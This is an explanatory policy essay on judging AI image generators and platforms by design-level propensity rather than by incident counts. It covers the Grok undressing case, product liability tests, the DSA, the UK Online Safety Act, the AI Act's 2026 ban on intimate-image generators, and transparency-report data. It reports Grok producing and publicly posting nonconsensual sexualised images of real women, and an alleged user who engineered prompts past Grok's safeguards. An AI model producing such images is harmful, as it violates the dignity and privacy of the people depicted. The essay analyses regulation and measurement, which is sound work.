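# Measuring misuse at the level of system design rather than counting incidents

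## Counting violations versus testing a design

Online platforms and AI systems can produce or spread harmful material, such as scams, threats or nonconsensual sexual images. One way to judge the safety of such a service is to count the harmful material that turns up. Another is to examine the service itself and estimate how likely it is to produce or spread a given harm when people misuse it in ways its provider should have expected. The two approaches can give very different results for the same service.

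A user uploads a photograph of a woman at a party to an image generator and asks for the same picture without her clothes. The generator sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. A *violating output* is any image, post, message or chatbot answer that breaks the law or the provider's rules. The *incident count* is the number of violating outputs that anyone finds, reports or removes in a given period. *Design-level propensity* is how likely the system, as built and configured, is to produce or spread a specified harm under stated conditions of use. For the generator, that might be the chance that a plain one-line request to undress a stranger produces the picture. The conditions matter because the chance may be very different for a user who spends an evening rewording the request.

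*Foreseeable misuse* is harmful use that a careful provider could have expected before release, and undressing strangers surely qualifies. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, people began making sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-manipulated images) of women almost as soon as the technology became public in 2017, and by 2019 pornography made up 96% of deepfakes online. The example is real. Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs inside the social network X, produced many such images from late December 2025. A *safeguard* is a feature meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a refusal, a filter, an age check, a default setting or an account ban.

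Several laws and authorities have a say over a generator like this:

- The Digital Services Act is the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties fall on *very large services*, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess "systemic risk": listed kinds of harm stemming from a service's design, functioning or use.
- The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates the very large services and supervises them directly.
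- The Online Safety Act is the UK's 2023 law on services where users share or search for content.
- Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act.
- The EU AI Act is a 2024 law on AI systems and models. It also speaks of "systemic risk", but there the phrase concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models.

The interest in design is fairly recent. PPC Land, a trade site on digital advertising, explains that the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 covered only what a platform did once it learned of specific unlawful material. It did not cover how the platform ranked or promoted that material.

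### What goes into an incident count

A simple identity shows why a count is a poor guide to a design:

detected incidents = misuse attempts × success rate × detection rate

The success rate is the share of attempts that yield a violating output. The detection rate is the share of those outputs that someone finds and records. Suppose two image generators each face 10,000 requests to undress somebody. System A complies with one request in five, and its provider catches one in twenty of the resulting images. System B complies with one request in fifty, and its provider catches half.

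| | Attempts | Success rate | Violating outputs | Detection rate | Detected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| System B | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| System A, better detection | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| System A, better detection and half the success rate | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

Each provider reports 100 incidents, but System A is ten times as prone to the harm. System A also has 1,900 images that nobody found, compared with 100 for System B.

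The lower rows show what happens when the provider of System A looks harder for misuse. If it catches a fifth of the images instead of a twentieth, its count rises from 100 to 400, although the generator makes as many images as before. If it also halves the success rate, it spares 1,000 people but still reports twice as many incidents as it did originally. A provider that cuts its moderation staff, by contrast, can expect its count to fall, which looks like an improvement.

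An outsider who sees only the count can't work out from it how many people tried, what share succeeded, or what share of the successes were detected. The provider may know how many people tried, but even the provider has trouble with the detection rate, since that requires an estimate of what nobody found. Random sampling helps, but has errors of its own. In a direct test, the tester makes the requests and looks at every answer, so the number of attempts is known and almost every violation is detected. The tester can then measure the success rate, which is called the *violation rate* in tests of AI systems. However, the tester's requests may not resemble those of real users.

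The identity also makes System A look slightly better than it is, because it holds the number of attempts fixed, and a permissive design probably attracts misuse. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, believes that the wave of requests to Grok began with adult performers asking for sexual images of themselves, according to Baldocchi. Other users then noticed that the same method worked on people who had not consented. If Grok had refused those later requests, onlookers would have had little reason to try.

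### Three things that "design" can mean

The "design" of an AI service can mean the model, the safeguards around it, or the product that delivers the results to an audience. Distinguishing them is useful because a provider can fix one without changing the others.

The model is the trained system that turns a request into an image, and its relevant properties are what it can produce and what it tends to produce. A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, so that the model draws nudity badly, or train the model to refuse such requests. A trained refusal is a borderline case because it is both part of the model and a safeguard.

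Other safeguards operate outside the model. A filter can screen the request before the model receives it, a classifier can inspect the finished image, and the provider can ban the account or restrict the feature to certain users. Safeguards can also target the wrong thing. X's response to the Grok images included blocking certain prompts in some countries. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* objects that a user in a country without the block can still generate an image of someone in a country with it, and the image crosses the border within minutes.

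The design also includes product features that spread the result, such as defaults, public replies and recommendation. Baldocchi considers Grok's images especially harmful because Grok could post them publicly on X. A generator that returned the same picture privately would have the same success rate but, most likely, a much smaller audience. On a platform with no generator, these features make up most of the design. A laboratory test of the bare model would not measure these features or any filter outside the model.

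The Just Security article argues that Grok has ended an older division of labour, in which the platform supplied the tools and users supplied the content. It reasons that when the provider's own system draws the image on a trivial request, detecting images and punishing users does not address the cause. The work of removal also grows with the volume of bad content and does not prevent new images. This argument seems right where a trivial request is enough to produce the image.

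Some providers dispute whether a plain request is enough to produce prohibited material. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. According to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company says he engineered prompts to defeat its safeguards. xAI is also defending a claim in London's High Court over whether the developer is responsible for what its users make. An incident count cannot settle this kind of dispute, but comparing the violation rates for plain and elaborate requests would at least help.

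### Where the idea comes from

Product liability law, which covers when a maker pays for injuries its goods cause, has separated defects in single items from defects in design for decades. In 1966 the Supreme Court of Nevada upheld $2,500 in damages for a man who found a decomposing mouse in his bottle of soda, a defect in that particular bottle. In 2017 the same court decided *Ford v. Trejo*, about a man who died when the roof of a Ford Excursion crushed in a rollover. That complaint was about the roof's design.

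CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a casebook chapter built on the 2017 ruling, sets out two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as people would reasonably expect and is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Clune (2024) found in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half of US states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectation test in favour of risk-utility.

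The evidence in *Trejo* illustrates what judging a design involves. Ford had done no physical roof-crush tests on the Excursion. Its internal guideline for vehicles under 8,500 pounds called for a roof strength-to-weight ratio of 1.725. Ford had no guideline for heavier vehicles such as the Excursion, which had a gross weight rating of 8,600 pounds and a ratio of 1.25. The widow's side argued that a stronger roof would have cost $70 more per vehicle, which Ford disputed. None of this evidence required counting roof failures, though the court also said that evidence of other accidents involving similar products can support a claim.

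Nevada kept the consumer-expectation test, partly because the maker may control all the information a plaintiff needs to prove that a better design existed. Outsiders judging an image generator face the same difficulty. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff would have to show that a version that refuses to undress strangers was feasible, and the court would weigh its cost and any legitimate uses it lost.

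Lawyers are now testing these theories against digital services. A US statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what third parties post, so victims of deepfakes have mostly had to pursue the individual offender. Two suits filed in January 2026, one by the commentator Ashley St. Clair and one a proposed class action, instead allege that Grok itself is a defective product. A federal judge in California has declined to pause a proposed class action over Grok's images or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that doesn't mean the judge has accepted the theory.

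In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms, in a case about harm to a child (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Negligence is related to strict liability, but it concerns how carefully the company behaved rather than the product itself. Because the finding covers "design or operation", it also doesn't establish how much of the blame fell on design.

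A court hears such a claim only after someone has been hurt. In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, who had helped to create Ofcom, proposed a duty that would apply earlier. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) sets out the full version, a statutory duty of care requiring companies to protect people from reasonably foreseeable harm arising from their services. They called the approach "systemic rather than content-based, preventative rather than palliative". They compared a social network to a privately owned public place, such as a bar or a theme park, whose operator is responsible for the conditions inside. They argued that because the operator of a social network chooses its software, its terms of service and the resources for enforcing them, it should be responsible for the foreseeable risks of those choices. The regulator would inspect the system,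 not individual items of speech.

The proposal became the framework for the Online Safety Act, according to the Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group that Woods advises.

Woods and Perrin's proposal still involves counting, though. Companies measure harm against a template from the regulator, publish the result, carry out a plan to reduce the harm and measure again. They measure the incidence of "artefacts" likely to cause harm, which can be pieces of content or aspects of the system, such as the way a recommendation algorithm works. If harm has not fallen, the company must plan again and may eventually face enforcement. If System A went through this cycle using its own detection figures, its provider would look like a failure despite having halved the success rate. User surveys, which Woods and Perrin also had in mind, would avoid this problem because they do not depend on what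 the company catches.

The legal scholar evelyn douek reached a similar view by studying content moderation, the writing and enforcing of a platform's rules on speech. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) starts with Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks. Within weeks, the automated systems enforcing the ban were hampering volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff, while still letting scammers' mask advertisements through. Douek argues that anyone can always find examples of both kinds of mistake on a platform of that size, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kind of error to prefer.

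Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, uses this point to criticise regulation. Lawmakers who give users ever more rights to contest individual decisions get "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter most come before anyone has posted anything. Douek told Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, that Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews moderation decisions, had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, so this ratio doesn't show that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A count of complaints therefore has a detection rate too, which depends on who notices a problem and who bothers to complain. With undressed photographs the bias may run the other way, since the person in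 the picture may never learn that it exists.

Douek accepts that an individual error may be the "canary in the coal mine" for a failing system. Not everyone accepted that Douek's argument was new. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that the picture of moderation Douek attacked was something of a straw man.

Deciding what standard to measure a system against is harder. In *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, Eder (2024) agrees that individual appeals cannot address many of the most important parts of moderation, and welcomes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments for that reason. But Eder finds that neither the platforms' own terms, nor fundamental rights, nor expert opinion readily supplies a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The lack of a standard matters little for sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults, which almost nobody defends,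 but it matters a great deal for harms such as damage to civic debate, where people disagree about what the harm is.

### Why counts persist

Violations are easy to count. A provider that removes images can log each removal, and a journalist or charity can tally public posts without the company's help. Testing a design requires more access, and the results go out of date faster because the system may have changed since the test. Woods and Perrin observed that outside researchers could not get enough information about what users experience to study harm over long periods, and that companies often update their software more than once a day.

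Counts are also concrete, since a lawyer can look at an existing image and say whether it is illegal. A system's propensity to produce illegal images is an estimate made under conditions that somebody chose, so a company that dislikes the result can always argue that real users behave differently.

The incidents in a count also happened to people. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* reports that the lead plaintiff in the January class action posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. A 98% refusal rate for such requests would be little comfort to her, because she needs that particular picture taken down. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, addresses this by requiring platforms to have a working procedure for removing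 such images, however rarely their systems produce them.

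## What EU and UK law require providers to assess

Some laws, such as the US Take It Down Act, apply only once a violating image exists. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK now also requires platforms to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Checking compliance with a 48-hour deadline requires little more than two timestamps per image.

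The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act both require providers to assess the risks of their services. The EU's AI Act also bans certain image generators and sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models. None of these laws sets a maximum rate of violating outputs, so it is often unclear what a provider must measure to show compliance.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 requires the provider of a very large service to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems", or from the way people use it. There are four categories of risk:

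- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, dignity, free expression and media pluralism;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Only the first category is limited to illegal content. The other three cover "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a provider can't wait for damage to appear before considering them. A sexual deepfake would probably fall under the first, second and fourth.

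The provider must also examine how five parts of its operation influence these risks: its recommender and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and their enforcement, advertising systems, and use of data. It must consider deliberate manipulation too, such as networks of fake accounts.

Whether a provider must assess these risks depends on its size. A provider with this duty must carry out an assessment when its duties start, at least once a year after that, and before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The pre-launch assessment comes closest to testing a design, because a feature that nobody has used has no incidents to count. But the provider initially decides which features are critical, so it may launch one without an assessment if it wrongly considers that feature minor.

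Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and its first example is changing the design of the service. A provider can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a careless assessment or inadequate measures, but a single illegal post does not breach either article. Providers must take account of how severe and how probable each risk is, which seems close to design-level propensity. However, the Act prescribes no unit or method, so a provider might offer an exposure rate, an experiment or a written judgement.

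Recent requests from the European Commission show how broad the assessment is. According to *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, on 2 December 2026 the Commission wrote to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs. It asked whether the services had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The questions were about how people find a generator, which testing the generator would not reveal.

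The Commission has also begun to apply the Act to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts ChatGPT's search users in the EU at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

OpenAI's new duties apply four months after the European Commission notifies it. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the date as "by January 2027", when OpenAI's first risk assessment is also due. Some reports say the duties begin at the end of November 2026, which is a month too early.

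It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also see a case that the chat function is a "related system" under Article 34, in which case OpenAI would have to assess it even though the designation rests on search. Even if that argument fails, OpenAI must still assess how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

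The model that writes the search answers seems to be a related system on any natural reading, since the search function could not work without it. It is less clear whether the assessment covers a conversation in which a teenager asks ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and it answers without searching. If it does not, OpenAI could comply fully with Article 34 without measuring one of the harms that people worry about most.

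### The Online Safety Act

Under section 1 of the UK's Online Safety Act, the Act's duties aim to make services "safe by design". This is a statement of purpose, which a provider cannot breach directly. The enforceable duties come later in the Act and apply to services of any size that have enough of a link to the UK and let users encounter each other's content or search the web.

Every such service must carry out an illegal-content risk assessment. For a service where users share content, section 9 requires the provider to consider who its users are, how its algorithms work, and how easily, quickly and widely content can spread. The provider must identify which "functionalities", such as livestreaming, direct messages, public comments and anonymous profiles, carry higher risks. It must also do a further assessment before making any significant change to the service's design or operation,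 a lower threshold than the Digital Services Act's "critical impact".

Providers of services that children are likely to use must also carry out a children's risk assessment. This covers some lawful material, including pornography and content that promotes eating disorders. It also covers features that affect how much time children spend on the service, and the Act's example is content that plays automatically.

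In its guidance, Ofcom asks providers to rate their risk for each of 17 kinds of priority illegal content as high, medium, low or negligible. It expects them to use evidence that includes user complaints and a review of past incidents. The assessment of the design therefore relies partly on incident counts, so problems with detecting incidents affect it too.

After the assessment, the provider must meet its safety duties. It must take proportionate measures, in the design or operation of the service, to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content and to manage the risks it has identified. It must also have systems for taking down illegal content swiftly once it knows the content is there. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaching any of these duties or the duty to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment.

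Many providers will look first to Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend measures based on a service's size and risks. Section 49 treats a provider that takes the recommended measures as having complied with the corresponding duty. This safe harbour gives providers certainty, but it lets Ofcom check whether a provider has adopted the measures instead of whether they work, which is much harder to establish. A provider might even identify a serious risk that no measure in the codes addresses and still be within the safe harbour.

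The Act covers AI chatbots only in part, because Parliament wrote its definitions for search engines and for services where users share content. Ofcom said in an open letter of November 2024 that the Act covers a service if users can share a chatbot's output with other users, or can build chatbots for others to talk to. A chatbot that searches several websites counts as a search service, and a tool that generates pornography must use effective age checks. A chatbot is therefore outside the Act if it talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography, however dangerous its answers are. In February 2026 the UK government announced that it would close this gap by extending the illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers.

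### The AI Act's ban on intimate-image generators

The EU's newest rule, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), directly addresses AI systems that generate abusive content. It added two prohibitions to the list of banned practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

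Almost any image model could produce such a picture if somebody worked on it for long enough, so much depends on when a capable system becomes a prohibited one. For providers, the conditions combine like this:

prohibited = intended for this purpose, or (foreseeable and reproducible, and without adequate safeguards)

The first branch covers apps that exist to undress people in images. The second covers general-purpose generators whose design, training or features make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The official text joins these two conditions with "and", although *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) presents missing safeguards as a separate ground for the ban. A provider can therefore lawfully sell a model that could easily undress strangers if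 it has good enough safeguards. Without them, the provider avoids the ban only if its system would not foreseeably produce these images.

The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, taking account of foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse the provider observes or hears about. Under Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, adequate measures match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. Examples include safeguards in the model's training, filters, restrictions on use and systems for detecting abuse.

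Of the duties discussed here, this one comes closest to making design-level propensity a legal test. The word "reproducible" suggests that a single anomalous image is not enough, and "demonstrably" suggests that the provider needs test results. But the regulation does not define "reproducible" or say how much reduction is sufficient. "Sufficiently reduce" is a softer standard than "reliably prevent", and where a recital and an article conflict, the article prevails. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply it, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Commission guidelines do not bind the courts even in final form, so judges may eventually have to decide how low a violation rate must be.

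The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Recital 12 excludes cartoonish images, and realistic images of partial nudity that do not reveal intimate parts. A system that only produced pictures like the bikini image in the January class action over Grok might well fall outside the ban. A test that scored every sexualised image as a violation would therefore overstate how often a system produces prohibited material.

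The rule for users is narrower. It prohibits using a system for the purpose of making this material, so accidental generation does not count. The rule applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the amending regulation did not change that definition. Stanciuc's view that the rule covers anyone who uses an app for that purpose therefore seems too broad. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would probably be dealt with under criminal law instead.

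National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enforce the ban. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million a year would face a maximum fine of €70,000, which may not deter its owner much, but the authorities can also order a product off the market.

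Small sites matter because they seem to host most of the harm. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50, of whom 46 were women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but only eight had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to an undressing tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties do not apply to sites this small. The AI Act has no size threshold, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it applies to providers wherever they are established. But a fine may be hard to collect from an anonymous operator overseas.

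Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further difficulty because their developers cannot filter requests on somebody else's computer or ban a user. Recital 12 allows for this by making the duty to correct misuse depend on what is reasonable given how the developer released the system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and gateway sites explicitly.

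### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a classification based on what the model can do. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a large impact on the EU, and can spread at scale through products built on the model.

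The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The article thus requires evidence from both tests, which mostly come before release, and incident reports, which come after it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

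The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, describes the assessment in detail. xAI signed only this chapter of the three. A company that follows the chapter identifies the systemic risks of its model, estimates how likely and severe they are, and compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. It then reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

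The Code lists a model's "propensities" separately from its capabilities among the sources of risk. For example, a model may be able to draw a nude stranger but almost never do so when asked. The Code's term is close to design-level propensity, although it concerns the model's own tendencies more than the finished product.

However, signatories to the Code must always assess four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material only as examples of further risks that a company should consider. After considering them, a signatory might conclude that they are not systemic for its model.

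Parts of the Code concern the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires providers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk, and to give those people enough money, information and computing power. An outsider can look for an organisation chart and a budget, but violation rates and incident counts would not show whether a company has met this commitment.

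Following the Code offers less protection than following Ofcom's codes. Article 55 lets a provider rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. But according to the European Union's 2026 regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance, so a provider that did everything in the Code could still, in principle, breach Article 55.

### One image generator under all four

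System A from the earlier comparison complied with one in five requests to undress somebody. A company could offer it in the EU and the UK in one of two forms. The first is a private website that has a modest number of users, does not let them see each other's pictures, and does not search the web. The second is built into a very large social network and posts its pictures as public replies.

| Duty | Private website | Built into a very large platform | Evidence that would bear on it |
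|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34–35 | Does not apply | Applies, probably before launch | How likely the images are to spread, how far, and how much harm they do |
| Online Safety Act | Age checks, if it can produce pornography | Illegal-content assessment, and a children's assessment if children are likely to use it | How public replies and similar features add to the risk; which code measures are in place |
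| AI Act ban | Applies | Applies | Violation rates for plain and reworded requests; how the provider responds to reported misuse |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Only if the underlying model is among the most capable | The same | Model evaluations and serious-incident reports |

Image models generally need much less computing power to train than leading language models, so Article 55 may not apply to either form. If the company built System A on another firm's very capable model, that firm would have the Article 55 duties.

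The ban applies to both forms, and System A almost certainly breaches it. If each request independently has a 20% chance of producing a picture, a user who makes ten attempts has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of getting at least one. That result is foreseeable and reproducible in any ordinary sense of the words, and the safeguards are hardly reliable.

System B, which complied with one request in fifty, is a closer case. A user who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting a picture (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the provider suspends any account after three refused requests of this kind, the chance falls to about 6%, even though the model is the same. A tester who measured only the model's violation rate would miss this effect, and would also miss whether users could get around the suspension by opening new accounts. These figures also assume that attempts are independent, but users learn which wordings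 work. A fair test therefore covers the whole system and uses testers who behave like persistent users.

The 100 incidents that each provider reported are relevant mainly to the duty to correct "observed or reported misuse". That duty gives providers a reason not to look for misuse, since a provider that never looks has less to correct. The duty to prevent the output applies regardless of how much the provider looks for misuse.

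Testers also face legal risk, because asking a generator for sexual images of children may itself be a crime. Recital 13 of the European Union's 2026 regulation lists testing for compliance with the ban as an example of legitimate use, but only where national law provides a defence.

In the second form, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act overlap. Under recital 32, the platform's risk assessment, measures and independent audit are the "first point of entry", and the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. Authorities need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, so a damaging test result in the platform's files might not be available for the AI Office's case.

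### Free speech and vagueness

Woods and Perrin compared a social network to a bar or a theme park. Critics of design duties can answer that a loose stair injures people regardless of what anyone says, whereas a post usually does harm through what it communicates. On this view, a duty to reduce the harm is a duty to show people fewer such posts, even lawful ones. A company facing a fine of 6% or 10% of its turnover will probably suppress too much. Users may never find out, because when a company changes its ranking algorithm, there is no removed post to appeal.

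An American court has accepted a version of this argument. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge and restrict speech on the state's behalf. The court did not reject all design rules, and it lifted the injunction against most of the rest of the law. In the UK, the government dropped proposed duties on lawful content harmful to adults in 2022 because of similar concerns.

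Defenders reply that lawmakers and regulators can write and enforce design duties without regard to viewpoint. A regulator can ask whether videos play automatically, whether strangers can message children, or whether one person can run a thousand accounts, and the answers do not depend on anyone's politics. The Online Safety Act requires providers to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, and Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires them to consider the effect on fundamental rights.

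This reply works very well for intimate images. A fake nude is prohibited whichever party its subject belongs to, and Shultz and colleagues found that the problem affects all the major political groups. The ban also doesn't cover many kinds of image, including those made with consent, medical images, and nudes that show nobody identifiable. The reply is weaker for "negative effects on civic discourse". Judging whether a ranking system damages public debate requires some view of what good debate looks like, and a regulator's view could unintentionally favour one side. Rules about misinformation have this problem, though rules about fake accounts or automated posting avoid most of it.

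Even a neutral rule can suppress lawful material. The easiest way to comply with the intimate-image ban is to refuse every request that involves nudity, including those from artists and doctors. Douek's point about two kinds of error applies here, so anyone testing a generator should also send it lawful requests and record how many it refuses. The ban does not require providers to count these refusals, so they have little legal reason to do so.

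The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. System B's provider cannot tell from the regulation whether a 2% violation rate is acceptable or whether it needs 0.2%, and it could be fined up to 7% of its turnover for guessing wrong. Lawyers are used to standards like "reasonable", which product liability has relied on for decades, but courts in those cases usually order compensation for an injury that has already happened. A regulator enforcing the ban can impose a fine before anyone has proved that a particular person suffered harm.

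A numerical limit would be clearer but easy to game. Providers would train their systems on the test requests, and a low rate measured in January could be meaningless by March if users had shared a new way around the filter. Ofcom's codes avoid this problem by specifying measures instead of results, but they also protect a provider whose measures don't work. Worked examples in the Commission's final guidelines would probably help more than a numerical limit, as long as the Commission updates them when people find new ways around the safeguards.

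## Counts, exposure rates and user surveys

Most figures that companies publish about harm come from observing a service in ordinary use. A company can count the violating outputs it acts on, or estimate an *exposure rate*, the share of all views, conversations or users that involve violating or harmful material, which platforms also call prevalence. It can also ask users what harms they have experienced. Counts reveal the least about a service's design, exposure rates reveal more, and surveys capture harms that the provider's rules don't cover.

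### The EU's record of moderation decisions

When an online platform removes or restricts a post in the EU, it must send the user a "statement of reasons". It must also send the statement to a public database, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the database's first 100 days, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) puts the figure for the second half of 2025 at 630 million. Both figures average about 3.5 million statements a day.

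The amount of harm may have changed despite the steady pace, because each statement records a platform's decision, and platforms may have become better or worse at finding violations. The total for the whole database would be an even worse measure of harm, since it includes online shops. *EU DSA*, a site that summarises the data, puts Google Shopping's removals of product listings at hundreds of millions a month.

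Comparing platforms is also difficult. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites Drolsbach and Pröllochs's finding that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. TikTok might host more violating posts, have stricter rules or catch more violations. The statements don't show which, because they leave out the posts themselves. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that platforms also tend to skip the optional fields that would help.

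Platforms must also publish summary reports, and since July 2025 the Commission has required them to use a common template. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first of these reports with the database and found problems of formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists brought the researchers' total to only 28.5 million. Google attributed possible overcounting to the difficulty of recognising one person across several devices, although its figures were for signed-in users. Overcounting users lowers any rate calculated per user. If the real Dutch total is 18 million or less, violations per YouTube user would appear to be less than half the true rate.

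Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, followed Instagram through its first four reports under the Act. Total removals fell by 91%, and Instagram did not explain why. Subtracting spam from the totals helps a little:

| Instagram report | All removals | Spam | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.3 million | Not listed | Unknown |
| Second | 37.0 million | 29.6 million | 7.4 million |
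| Third | 12.1 million | 5.2 million | 6.9 million |
| Fourth | 6.8 million | 3.2 million | 3.5 million |

Most of the fall in removals after the second report was in spam. Spammers may have given up, or Instagram may have started to block them before they could post, which would be an improvement in design that looks like a decline in enforcement. In the first report, the named categories covered fewer than 5 million of the 76.3 million removals, so readers can't tell what most of the removals were for. Removals for hate speech halved between the third and fourth reports, which could reflect a drop in either hate speech or enforcement.

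The same study checked whether Instagram's reports agreed with its database entries. For the period of the third report, Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations and the database listed 12.6 million. For the fourth, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database listed 23.7 million. Since the gap changed direction, scaling one source by a constant factor would not make the two match.

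Some inconsistencies in these records concern how moderation works, the part most relevant to design. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that X's early database entries described its moderation as entirely manual, while its own reports acknowledged automated tools. Instagram gave an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, and TikTok an "error rate" of 1.4%. These rates cannot safely be compared, because a company's overturn rate normally depends on how many users appeal, whereas an error rate could come from rechecking a sample of decisions.

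### Bans and reports from AI companies

AI companies publish counts too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, regularly reports how many accounts it has banned, how many users appealed and how many bans it reversed. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. These figures show that the companies find misuse and act on it, but not how often their models helped with it before the ban.

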